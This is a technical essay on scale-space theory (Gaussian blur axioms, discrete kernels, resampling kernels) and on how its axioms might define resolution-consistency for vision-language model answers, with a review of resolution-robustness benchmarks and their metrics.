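Any *α* other than 2 violates non-enhancement. Values above 2 also violate positivity. Values between 0 and 2 preserve positivity, but their kernels have such long tails that the variance is infinite. Shocher notes that requiring a finite variance is another way to select the Gaussian.

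Other proofs start from different assumptions. In the version that Pauwels outlines, Yuille and Poggio assume that the kernel is symmetric, keeps the same shape at all scales and fades to zero with distance. They also assume that blurring never creates new zero-crossings of the second derivative. They show that blurring some signal would create one unless the kernel satisfies a particular differential equation. A change of variables turns that equation into the diffusion equation, which implies the semigroup property, so they don't need to assume it.

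Lindeberg's 2011 theorem assumes neither scale covariance nor rotational symmetry. As Lindeberg restates it, linearity, shift invariance, the semigroup property, non-enhancement and some technical smoothness conditions are enough to imply

∂*L*/∂*t* = ½ ∇ᵀ(Σ∇*L*) − *δ*ᵀ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the vector of the two first derivatives, the matrix Σ sets the shape of the blur, and the vector *δ* makes the picture drift sideways as it blurs. Mirror symmetry removes the drift, and rotational symmetry makes the blur round, which leaves the ordinary Gaussian. Scale covariance then follows without being assumed. The Gaussian result therefore doesn't depend on one particular list of axioms, although all the proofs assume linearity, shift invariance and some ban on new structure.

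### Scale spaces with fewer axioms

Without rotational symmetry, the same equation allows elongated Gaussians, which form the affine scale space. These are useful for images of a flat surface taken at an angle, where the surface looks squeezed in one direction. A round blur in one view then corresponds to an elongated blur in the other. Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, uses derivatives of these Gaussians to model cells in the primary visual cortex.

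Without linearity, the Gaussian is no longer the only kernel or process that satisfies causality. Pauwels credits Hummel with observing that Koenderink's causality is equivalent to a maximum principle for a class of diffusion equations. Many equations in that class are non-linear. Perona and Malik opened up this direction, and later researchers designed diffusion processes that adapt to the picture, for example by blurring less across strong edges.

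Real lenses also depart from the axioms. A lens has a finite opening, so it transmits no waves above some cutoff frequency, whereas exp(−*ct*|*ω*|^*α*) never reaches zero. Shocher concludes that no real camera blur is exactly Gaussian. The difference can be very small, because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves only 0.7% of the contrast at the Nyquist limit.

Shocher's alternative starts from the measured blur of a particular camera and derives the resize that would reproduce an optical zoom. The resulting resizes are linear, and successive reductions combine correctly, but the kernels need not share one shape. Non-enhancement isn't guaranteed either, since a resize that accurately imitates a camera can still make a peak higher. Anyone who wants non-enhancement has to choose a blur that has it.

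### New peaks in two dimensions

Witkin observed that Gaussian blur never increases the number of peaks and dips in a one-dimensional signal, but in a two-dimensional image it can create a new peak. Pauwels explains how this happens using the example of two hills joined by a narrow ridge.

Suppose a narrow ridge climbs all the way from hill B to a higher hill A. The top of B is then not a local maximum, because the ridge rises from it. Blurring lowers the ridge much faster than the broad hills, since the ridge has low ground close by on both sides. A dip soon forms between the hills, and B becomes a local maximum. A correctly blurred picture can therefore show two separate bright spots where the sharp picture shows one connected shape.

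The same thing happens in a formula simple enough to check by hand. Write *x* and *y* for the two coordinates and take

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*³ + 3*x* − 6(*x* + 1)*y*²

This surface has no local maximum anywhere. Gaussian blur turns it into

*L*(*x*, *y*; *t*) = *x*³ + 3(1 − *t*)*x* − 6(*x* + 1)*y*² − 6*t*

Along the ridge *y* = 0, the slope is 3*x*² + 3(1 − *t*), which is positive everywhere when *t* < 1. Once *t* passes 1, a local maximum appears at *x* = −√(*t* − 1), and it lasts until *t* = 2. At *t* = 1.25, for example, the peak is at *x* = −0.5.

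The new peak does not violate non-enhancement. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1.25, the value at *x* = −0.5 falls from −1.625 to −7.25, and the point becomes a peak only because the ridge beside it falls faster. Non-enhancement restricts how the height of an existing peak may change, not the number of peaks. Theorists use it for images because the stronger rule, that no new peak may appear, would exclude the Gaussian too.

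Yuille and Poggio found a version of non-creation that holds in two dimensions. It applies to the contours where the sum of the two second derivatives is zero, which early researchers used to locate edges. Gaussian blur never makes such a contour appear from nothing, but it can split an existing one in two. A level line around a dark dumb-bell shape can split in the same way when brightness from outside fills in the narrow middle.

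### The theory on a pixel grid

The axioms so far apply to continuous images. To apply a Gaussian to pixels, programmers usually take the height of the bell curve at each whole-pixel position as that pixel's weight. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) shows that this sampled Gaussian loses several exact properties when the blur is narrow. The table gives the weights for a single row of pixels. The last column gives the weights for an alternative that Lindeberg derived directly for discrete signals.

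| Intended *σ* (pixels) | Sampled Gaussian: centre weight | Sum of weights | Actual *σ* | Discrete kernel: centre weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

At an intended width of 0.3 pixels, the sampled Gaussian makes a flat grey row 34% brighter and hardly blurs it. The semigroup property also fails, because applying this blur twice makes the row 80% brighter, while a single sampled Gaussian with the combined variance makes it only 6% brighter. Dividing the weights by their sum corrects the brightness but leaves the blur too narrow.

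Another option is to average the bell curve over the width of each pixel. The weights then add up to 1, but for wider blurs the averaging adds about 1/12 to the variance, so an intended standard deviation of 1 becomes about 1.04. With both methods, a blurred row never has more peaks and dips than the original, but it can have more than a less blurred version of the same row.

Lindeberg's discrete kernel avoids these problems. Its weights are

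*T*(*n*; *t*) = e^(−*t*) *I*ₙ(*t*)

where *n* is the distance from the centre in pixels and *I*ₙ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that most mathematical software can compute. The kernel comes from a version of the diffusion equation that uses differences between neighbouring pixels instead of derivatives:

∂*L*(*n*; *t*)/∂*t* = ½ [*L*(*n* − 1; *t*) − 2*L*(*n*; *t*) + *L*(*n* + 1; *t*)]

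If pixel *n* is at least as bright as both its neighbours, the right-hand side cannot be positive, so no peak can get brighter. The kernel's weights are never negative, they add up to exactly 1, and their variance is exactly *t*. Blurring by *s* and then by *t* gives exactly the same result as blurring once by *s* + *t*. In one dimension, the number of peaks and dips never rises as the blur increases. For images, software applies the kernel along the rows and then along the columns, and non-enhancement still holds.

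The choice of method matters mainly for narrow blurs. Lindeberg finds that the sampled Gaussian is a very good approximation once the standard deviation exceeds about one pixel. Very fine scales still matter for neural networks built from Gaussian derivatives, which tend to learn them during training.

Some of the continuous axioms have no exact counterpart on a grid. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) lists the discrete axioms for one-dimensional signals: linearity and shift invariance, the semigroup property, smooth change with scale, normalisation, non-enhancement and mirror symmetry. The list omits scale covariance, which would require all kernels to be stretched copies of one shape. This is impossible on a grid because stretching a set of pixel weights by a factor of 1.5, for example, would put most of them between pixels. A square grid also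 rules out exact rotational symmetry, because it looks the same only after quarter turns.

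## Can the scale-space axioms specify a model's answers?

The scale-space axioms apply to images, but a consistency requirement applies to a model's answers, which are words and numbers. Some of the axioms carry over to answers with little change, others make sense only for the resampling step, and linearity has no useful counterpart.

No published work appears to translate the axioms one by one into requirements on answers, so the translation below is a new proposal. Related work mostly applies the axioms inside a neural network. *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) uses the semigroup axiom to design network layers, and *PDE-CNNs* (2024) adapts a list of axioms for network design but leaves out causality. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a rule for outputs, using the semigroup axiom to prove that an image classifier's label stays the same when the image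 is blurred.

### One axiom at a time

| Axiom for images | Counterpart for answers | Is it sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Semigroup | The answer does not depend on the resizing route | Yes |
| Scale covariance | Pixel positions and lengths scale with the picture, and other answers stay the same | Yes, above the minimum size for the question |
| Shift invariance | Positions move with the picture, and other answers stay the same | Yes, with some tolerance |
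| Rotational symmetry | Directions turn with the picture, and other answers stay the same | Only for small turns or certain questions |
| Causality | A smaller copy yields no claim that the larger one does not support | Yes, as monotone refinement |
| Positivity and normalisation | None | Useful for limiting changes in pixel values |
| Linearity | The answer to a blend of two pictures is a blend of the two answers | No |

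Let *T*ₜ blur an image by an amount *t*. The semigroup axiom then becomes

*A*(*T*ᵣ(*T*ₜ(*x*)), *q*) = *A*(*T*ᵣ₊ₜ(*x*), *q*)

If the blur itself satisfies the axiom, the model receives the same image on both sides, so any deterministic model passes. The requirement tests the model only when the result of resizing depends on the steps taken, as it does in the standard libraries that Shocher examined.

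*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) requires, for covariance, that the transformation of the output not depend on the image. Multiplying a pixel coordinate by the scale factor meets this condition, and so does leaving a name or a count unchanged. The condition matters for answers too, because without it the transformation could turn any answer into any other, and every model would count as covariant. Monotone refinement is not a kind of covariance, because how much detail a smaller copy loses depends on what the image shows.

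Shift invariance needs some tolerance because moving a receipt one pixel to the right can change which pixels a resize keeps, even though the receipt's total stays the same. Rotational symmetry is harder to apply to answers. Li and colleagues reasonably treat a car turned by 10° as still a car, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so rotational symmetry works better as a condition on the blur alone.

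Linearity fails even when the answers are numbers. Suppose one receipt has a total of £48.60 and another has a total of £51.20. An equal blend of the two photographs shows two overlapping totals, but a linear model would have to answer £49.90, which appears on neither receipt. Defining addition as pooling the claims in two answers doesn't work either. If two pictures each show a white caption on a black background, keeping the brighter pixel at every point usually makes both captions unreadable. Lindeberg's reason for requiring linearity, to avoid irreversible early decisions, doesn't apply to answers, because an answer is a decision made at the last stage.

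Causality corresponds only loosely to monotone refinement, because an accurate model can break monotone refinement on images that obey causality. For example, Gaussian blur can split one connected bright shape into two separate spots. If a model correctly counts one shape in the sharp image and two in the blurred one, the second count is a claim that the sharp image does not support.

Real models break monotone refinement for worse reasons. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three older open models on questions from twelve benchmarks, using the original images and seven increasingly blurred versions. The strongest blur made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. Depending on the model, 9.5% to 17% of answers changed at some level of blur but matched the original again at the strongest. This breaks monotone refinement unless the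 model abstained in between.

Another 29% to 48% of the answers never changed. These answers satisfy monotone refinement even when the blurred picture no longer supports them. At every blur level, one model's answer was that some cows were eating hay, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from visual details to the general association between cows and hay.

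### Proving that a label survives blurring

Li and colleagues turn the semigroup axiom into a guarantee by adding random blur. Their classifier blurs many copies of each input, each by a random amount, and returns the most common label. If an attacker has already blurred the image, the variances of the two blurs add, so the attacker can only shift the distribution of total blur.

The argument is short when the random variance follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. Suppose that the classifier labels the original image "dog" for 95% of the random blurs. Adding a variance *a* beforehand can make any set of total blurs at most e^(*a*/*m*) times as likely. The share of other labels is then at most 0.05 e^(*a*/*m*), and "dog" keeps its majority as long as

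*a* < *m* ln 10 ≈ 2.3*m*

When the mean variance is 10, extra blur with a variance below 23 (a standard deviation of about 4.8 pixels) cannot change the label.

Li and colleagues certified correct labels for 51.6% of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, under every Gaussian blur with a variance up to 36. The certificates are statistical, with 99.9% confidence. An undefended classifier labelled only 8.2% correctly when the researchers searched for the most damaging blur in that range.

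Resizing does not fit this method because two successive resizes with interpolation are usually not equivalent to a single resize. Li and colleagues instead tested many sizes and calculated how much the pixels could change between them. For size changes of up to 30%, they certified 26.4% of the photographs. The undefended classifier had no guarantee, but it got 49.8% correct under their strongest attacks, compared with 36.4% for the defended one.

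### Testing common kernels

Block averaging, which is area resampling by a whole-number factor, composes exactly. Averaging groups of *a* pixels, and then groups of *b* of the results, gives the average over groups of *ab*:

(1/*b*) Σ [(1/*a*) Σ *x*] = (1/*ab*) Σ *x*

Shrinking an image by area averaging in two steps gives the same result as shrinking it once by the combined factor if the image divides evenly into blocks and the software doesn't round the values between steps. This fails for fractional factors. Shrinking a row by a factor of 1.5 and then by 4/3 halves its length, but the first new pixel is an average of the first three source pixels, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Halving the row directly gives the first two pixels a weight of 1/2 each.

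Bilinear resizing fails even for whole-number factors. With a correctly stretched kernel, shrinking a row to a quarter of its length in one step uses the weights

(1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1) / 32

while halving it twice uses

(1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6, 3, 1) / 64

A single white pixel (255) next to the centre of the new pixel therefore contributes 56 in one step but only 48 in two.

Shrinking an image in two Gaussian steps gives the same blur as shrinking it in one, if the software accounts for the blur already in the picture. Worrall and Welling's general formula for the variance to add is *s*₀/*a*² − *s*₀, where *s*₀ is the initial variance and *a* is the fraction to which the image shrinks. For a camera blur with a variance of 0.25, each halving adds 0.75 in units of the current pixels. The second halving adds 3 in units of the original pixels, for a total of 3.75, which is also what a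 single reduction to a quarter adds. Stretching the kernel without subtracting *s*₀ would add 5 in two steps and 4 in one.

The table compares common kernels when they halve an image. All except nearest-neighbour are stretched. The bicubic figures are for the version in Pillow.

| Kernel | Negative weights? | Do two halvings equal one reduction to a quarter? | Most that a pixel change can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
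| Nearest-neighbour | no | depends on how the software rounds positions | ×1 |
| Area | no | yes | ×1 |
| Bilinear | no | no | ×1 |
| Bicubic | yes | no | ×1.41 |
| Lanczos (three lobes) | yes | no | ×1.97 |
| Gaussian | no | yes, if the software allows for earlier blur, apart from small grid errors | ×1 |

The natural way to satisfy scale covariance is to keep one kernel shape and stretch it to suit each shrink factor. However, Shocher proves that no family of kernels stretched this way can exactly match what the same camera would record from both *a* times and *a*² times as far away.

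### How much can a change in the pixels grow?

The last column of the table follows from a simple limit. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to study faint patterns that people can add to photographs to stop AI editors from altering them. Editing software usually shrinks a photograph first, so the patterns must survive the resizing.

Suppose that someone changes each source pixel *i* by *δ*ᵢ, and that no change is larger than *ε* in either direction. A new pixel with kernel weights *k*ᵢ then changes by Σ *k*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1,

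|Σ *k*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ| ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ|*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* Σ *k*ᵢ = *ε*

A non-negative, normalised kernel cannot increase the maximum size of a change. When some weights are negative, the limit rises from *ε* to *ε* Σ|*k*ᵢ|. When Lanczos is used to halve an image, the absolute weights sum to 1.97. An attacker who may change each source pixel by 10 brightness levels can therefore change a new pixel by almost 20, as long as the result stays between black and white.

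The limit also applies to accidental changes. Rounding to whole brightness levels changes each pixel by at most half a level, and a later resize with a non-negative kernel cannot raise the error above that.

None of this limits the effect on the answer. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, create pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but become identical after downscaling, even with block averaging. If software averages two neighbouring pixels, adding 60 to one and subtracting 60 from the other leaves the average unchanged. Enough of these changes can form a mark that is obvious at full size but missing from the half-size copy. As with the mirrored dog photographs, a model that answers correctly about both originals must abstain on the shared small copy to satisfy monotone refinement.

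### A model that satisfies monotone refinement

The semigroup axiom can also guarantee monotone refinement for a model with a particular design. Suppose that a program, called the reader, examines one picture at a time and lists the claims that the picture supports. Let *r*(*x*) be its list for image *x*. The model runs the reader on its input and on every blurrier version of it, then reports all the claims together:

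*A*(*x*) = ⋃ *r*(*T*ₜ(*x*)), over all *t* ≥ 0

Now suppose the input is *T*ₛ(*x*), a copy with extra blur *s*. Further blurring by *t* gives a total of *s* + *t*, so

*A*(*T*ₛ(*x*)) = ⋃ *r*(*T*ᵤ(*x*)), over all *u* ≥ *s*

Every level in this union is also available from the original image, which has the levels between 0 and *s* as well. Therefore

*A*(*T*ₛ(*x*)) ⊆ *A*(*x*)

and the model makes no claim about the blurred copy that it does not also make about the original. The proof uses only the semigroup axiom. The blur doesn't have to be Gaussian or linear, and the model doesn't need to know how blurred its input already is. For a hybrid image, the model would report both the tiger and the cheetah at full size.

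Jansson and Lindeberg use a similar argument to get equality. Their network processes an image at many sizes and keeps the largest response. In theory, if the sizes extend infinitely in both directions, rescaling the input leaves the set of sizes unchanged, so the largest response stays the same. Blur works in only one direction, so the set of levels shrinks and the argument gives inclusion instead of equality.

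A real model can use only a finite number of levels, and the guarantee depends on which ones. If the model repeatedly halves a 1024-pixel image by block averaging until one pixel remains, a 512-pixel copy made the same way produces the same levels except the largest. But if the model always stops after four levels, it uses 1024, 512, 256 and 128 pixels for the original and 512, 256, 128 and 64 for the copy. The 64-pixel level is new, so the guarantee no longer holds. Stopping at a fixed pixel size avoids this problem, but a 700-pixel copy still falls outside the guarantee because halving the original never produces that size.

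The proof for blurred images does not involve pixels. It extends to resized copies only if the reader gives the same list for the same smooth picture, whichever pixel grid stores it. Vision-language models don't reliably do this. Schild and de Melo found that answers about resized versions of one image can depend on how the model divides each version into tokens. Very fine detail also causes a problem, because the effect of a narrow blur depends on how the software adapts it to the grid.

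One remedy is to interpolate every level onto the same grid before the reader examines it. If a level is blurry enough, both grids contain nearly the same picture, so the reader receives nearly the same pixels. It would still have to ignore the small differences.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

The guarantee works best for claims that something is present, such as "there is a dog" or "the sign includes the word STOP". It works less well for negations. A heavily blurred receipt supports the claim "there is no text", so the model also reports this claim for the sharp receipt, next to the total of £48.60. The blurred receipt's list is still a subset of the sharp receipt's list, but the sharp receipt's list contradicts itself. If the model resolves the contradiction in favour of the sharper level, "there is no text" disappears from the sharp receipt's list but stays on the blurred one's,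 which violates monotone refinement.

Exact counts have the same problem, because two distant cars can blur into one. Replacing "one car" with "at least one car" works here but not in every case, because blur can also split one bright shape into two spots, and "at least two spots" is then true only of the blurred picture.

Questions with a single answer are difficult for a similar reason. If the reader finds a total of £48.60 at full size and misreads it as £46.60 at a blurrier level, the full list contains both. A model that must choose one will probably take the total from the sharpest level it can read. Its answers to the large and small copies then disagree, as they would without the extra levels.

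False positives spread in the other direction, from blurred levels to the original. If the reader mistakes a blurred bush for a face, the model must report a face in the sharp picture too. Suppose the reader has a 2% chance of making a false claim at each of ten levels, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false claim in the original's list is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Errors at neighbouring levels probably often coincide, which would make the increase smaller. Even so, such a model becomes consistent partly by repeating its mistakes about small copies when it describes the large one.

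### What the axioms leave open

Suppose a model says which side of a picture an object is on, and satisfies every sensible relation in the first table. Swapping "left" and "right" in all its answers would make the correct ones wrong without breaking any of those relations, so the relations cannot determine what the answers should mean.

Hybrid images show that the scale-space axioms do not determine what a picture means. Gaussian blur satisfies every axiom on any image, including a hybrid image that looks like a tiger until blurring makes it look like a cheetah. The axioms do not specify the blur level at which this happens, or even distinguish this change from the gradual loss of detail in a photograph of one animal.

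Scale-space theory can therefore help someone choose how to resize an image, decide which routes to compare and calculate how coordinates should change. It doesn't determine which answers count as the same, which answers support others, or how small an image can get before a question becomes unanswerable, so people still have to decide these things. They could write the rules for a receipt total in a few lines, but for an open-ended description they would have to decide, for example, whether "a man waving" supports "a person greeting someone".

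## How much do answers change with resolution?

To find out how small an image can get before models stop answering correctly, researchers have to test the models. They have shrunk sharp images step by step, enlarged or padded images without adding detail, and distorted images in many other ways. Most published results are for models released between 2023 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

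### Shrinking sharp images

Res-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 1,200 questions about images that are more than 1,344 pixels wide and high. Automatic filters reduced 69,840 candidate questions from 13 existing benchmarks to 2,868, partly by removing those that two strong models could both answer without the picture. Human reviewers chose the final set from the remaining questions. The researchers made twelve copies of each image, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, and tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025.

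All eight models were more accurate at the largest image size than at the smallest, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Most of the gain came from increases at the smaller sizes. Doubling the longer side from 112 to 224 pixels added 2 to 8 points, while doubling it from 672 to 1,344 added 0.4 to 4.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered 42.0% of the questions correctly at 112 pixels, 57.1% at 448 and 59.5% at 1,344.

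These averages hide large differences between tasks. For coarse perception, such as recognising the type of scene or style of picture, a straight line fitted to all the models' results rises by only 1.7 percentage points per 1,000 pixels. For reading text, it rises by 37 points. Fine-grained perception, reasoning about objects, logic and mathematics lie in between, with weak upward trends and irregular changes from one size to the next. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on some of the narrower tasks.

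| Task | 112 px | 224 px | 448 px | 896 px | 1,344 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene | 83% | 81% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| Comparing objects | 72% | 81% | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| Counting objects | 40% | 47% | 42% | 44% | 48% |
| Geometry | 29% | 23% | 29% | 28% | 32% |
| Reading text in scenes | 25% | 48% | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| Questions about documents | 21% | 31% | 60% | 82% | 84% |
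| Extracting key information | 2% | 19% | 46% | 69% | 71% |

Extracting key information means finding particular fields in a document, such as the total on a receipt. GPT-4o almost always failed at this on the smallest copies. Its accuracy rose quickly as the copies got larger and levelled off at about 900 pixels, so a straight line describes the results poorly. This pattern is consistent with a minimum image size that depends on the question. Reading a document takes several hundred pixels, although a thumbnail is enough to recognise a kitchen.

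Accuracy can stay flat across resolutions for different reasons. GPT-4o's accuracy on scenes stayed near 80% because the smallest copy already contained enough information. Its accuracy on geometry stayed near 30%, probably because the model could not solve most of the problems at any size.

Smaller copies also produce fewer visual tokens in many models, which could lower accuracy even if no detail were lost. Li and colleagues tested this by padding small images, apparently using Qwen2.5-VL, since its scores match the unpadded results. Padding 448-pixel images to larger sizes changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.1 points, whereas real 896-pixel copies scored 6.6 points higher. Most of the loss seems to come from missing detail.

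Super-resolution, in which a neural network enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, raised accuracy on 224-pixel images by 2.8 points, about a third of the 8.7-point gain from real 448-pixel copies. However, the added detail is a guess, and Schild and de Melo excluded super-resolution from their own experiments because it produced invented textures, particularly in fine-grained regions.

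### When an improvement counts as instability

Res-Bench measures instability with the absolute continuous error, or ACE. Let Acc(*i*) be a model's accuracy at the *i*-th size, counting from the smallest. Then

ACE = Σ |Acc(*i* + 1) − Acc(*i*)|

The relative continuous error, or RCE, divides this sum by the model's average accuracy over all sizes:

RCE = ACE / mean accuracy

A lower ACE is supposed to mean greater robustness, but ACE treats gains and losses in accuracy alike, so a model that makes good use of extra detail scores badly. As the images grew, the accuracy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 rose from 0.363 to 0.585 without falling at any step, and its ACE of 0.222 equals the total rise. Five of the other seven models have a lower ACE, although the accuracy of each fell at some step.

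Subtracting the net rise from ACE fixes this. If accuracy drops and then recovers, ACE includes the lost points twice, once in the fall and once in the recovery, so the subtraction leaves twice the sum of all the drops.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 px | Accuracy at 1,344 px | Net rise | ACE | ACE minus net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
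| InternVL-2.5 | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.153 | 0.170 | 0.017 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.204 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 0.026 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.038 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.237 | 0.299 | 0.062 |

The correction moves MiniCPM-o from sixth place to first and mPLUG-Owl3 from first to sixth. Li and colleagues suspect that mPLUG-Owl3's low ACE is an artefact, because the model's accuracy is poor at every size, which leaves it little room to vary.

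The correction also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that native-resolution models are less robust than models that cut images into tiles. Of the two native-resolution models, Qwen2.5-VL still has the worst score overall, but Kimi-VL now falls between the tile-based InternVL-2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. Five models are too few to settle the question.

There is still a case for reporting the uncorrected ACE, because someone who only has small pictures will care that Qwen2.5-VL loses 24 points on them, whatever the reason. However, that loss shows how much the model depends on detail, and a consistency requirement should allow a model to extract less information from a smaller copy.

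Chance also inflates ACE. If one answer in twenty switched between right and wrong at each step, in random directions, a model with no overall trend would still have an expected ACE of about 0.06 on 1,200 questions. That is as large as any of the corrected values in the table. On 42 questions, the group size implied by GPT-4o's scores for locating objects, the expected ACE would be about 0.3. GPT-4o's actual ACE for locating objects is 0.62, compared with only 0.46 for reading text in scenes, where its accuracy more than doubled. ACE values for small groups of questions therefore mean little without an estimate of the noise.

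### Enlarging and padding

A model should give the same answer for an enlarged copy of an image as for the original, if the copy stays within the model's size limit. Schild and de Melo tested this with 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks, on ten models ranging from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to Qwen3-VL (2025). They enlarged each image by factors from 1.5 to 6. Separately, they padded the images with white, either in both directions or in only one. Padding in one direction produces a very wide or tall canvas.

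Their first metric is the area under the scaling curve, or AUSC. It uses only the questions that a model answered correctly about the original image. If Acc(*T*ⱼ) is the share of those questions that the model still gets right on the *j*-th of *M* altered versions, then

AUSC = 1/(*M* − 1) · Σ ½ [Acc(*T*ⱼ) + Acc(*T*ⱼ₊₁)]

This is an average in which the first and last versions count half. A model that keeps all its correct answers scores 1. The table gives the results with padded images in the centre of the canvas.

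| Model | Accuracy on originals | AUSC, enlarged | AUSC, padded in both directions | AUSC, padded in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.562 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.604 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.466 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.627 | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.499 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.569 |
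| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.723 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.499 | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.521 |

Every model lost some of its correct answers when the images were enlarged, from an average of 11% for Mistral's Pixtral to 32% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Pixtral was the most stable model under enlargement but the least stable under one-way padding, so using only one kind of test could give a very misleading picture of a model's stability.

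Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were more accurate on the original images but less stable when the images were enlarged. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more stable than the smaller one. Question type probably matters too, since many of the Qwen models lost more correct answers on charts and mathematical diagrams than on general questions.

Padding tests different things in different models. LLaVA-1.5 has a fixed input size, so padding leaves fewer pixels for the picture itself, and the model's drop in performance partly reflects this lost detail.

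Enlarging an image should hardly change what LLaVA-1.5 receives, because the software shrinks it back. The model still lost a quarter of its correct answers. Its accuracy was only 35%, so many of those answers may have been guesses.

### Four metrics, four rankings

The second metric, the prediction variance score or PVS, covers the questions that AUSC leaves out. It is the share of initially wrong answers that become right on an altered version:

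PVS(*T*ⱼ) = (initially wrong answers that are right on *T*ⱼ) / (all initially wrong answers)

A high score means that many of a model's errors depend on the image's resolution. Schild and de Melo also calculated ACE and RCE for their ten models. The next table gives the overall results for six of them, with each model's stability rank in brackets.

| Model | ACE | RCE | AUSC | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
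| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.054 (1st) | 0.091 (1st) | 0.863 (1st) | 0.368 (5th) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.078 (3rd) | 0.191 (5th) | 0.793 (7th) | 0.326 (joint 1st) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.102 (6th) | 0.348 (8th) | 0.666 (9th) | 0.326 (joint 1st) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.109 (joint 7th) | 0.195 (6th) | 0.816 (joint 4th) | 0.408 (6th) |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.170 (9th) | 0.435 (10th) | 0.664 (10th) | 0.427 (8th) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.173 (10th) | 0.429 (9th) | 0.669 (8th) | 0.477 (10th) |

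LLaVA-1.5 can be one of the most stable models or one of the least stable, depending on the metric. To see how metrics can disagree, suppose a model always answers 20% of a set of four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, choosing again for each version of the image. Another 20% of its answers are right by chance, so its accuracy is 40%. On a second version, the reliable 20% stay right but only a quarter of the lucky answers do, so its AUSC is (20 + 5)/40 = 0.625. A quarter of its wrong answers become right, so its PVS is 0.25. Its expected accuracy is the same for every version, so its ACE is zero apart from sampling noise.

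ACE misses changes that cancel out, while AUSC counts unlucky second guesses as well as real failures. Schild and de Melo present AUSC as independent of a model's baseline accuracy, but that is only partly true, because lucky guesses make up a larger share of a weak model's correct answers and can be lost when the model guesses again.

The published PVS values need careful interpretation because at least one doesn't match the formula. Under the formula, the average PVS over all versions should equal the share of all answers that change from wrong to right, divided by the share that were wrong at first. For Llama-3.2 that gives 0.166, but the reported PVS is 0.477. The reported figure may count a question as rescued if the model, after first getting it wrong, answers it correctly in any of several versions. If so, the figure will grow as researchers test more versions, and it will include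 more lucky guesses. Schild and de Melo infer that poor default tokenization causes a substantial share of the models' errors, but the PVS values alone can't establish that.

Grading adds some noise as well. Schild and de Melo used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to grade answers that software could not check directly, and it agreed with human graders on just over 97% of a sample. A grading mistake on one version of an image but not another makes a stable answer look unstable.

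All four metrics depend only on whether answers are correct. If a receipt's total is £48.60 and a model reads £46.60 on one copy and £71.20 on another, none of the metrics registers a change. They also treat "cannot tell" on a tiny copy the same as a confident misreading, so they cannot test monotone refinement.

### Resizing compared with other distortions

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compares resizing with other image distortions, such as noise, fog and heavy compression. It applies 49 kinds of distortion, 42 of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, most of them released in 2025. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

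The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench for two of the families, in percentage points.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL: weak | medium | strong | InternVL3.5: weak | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (×1.5, ×3, ×6) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
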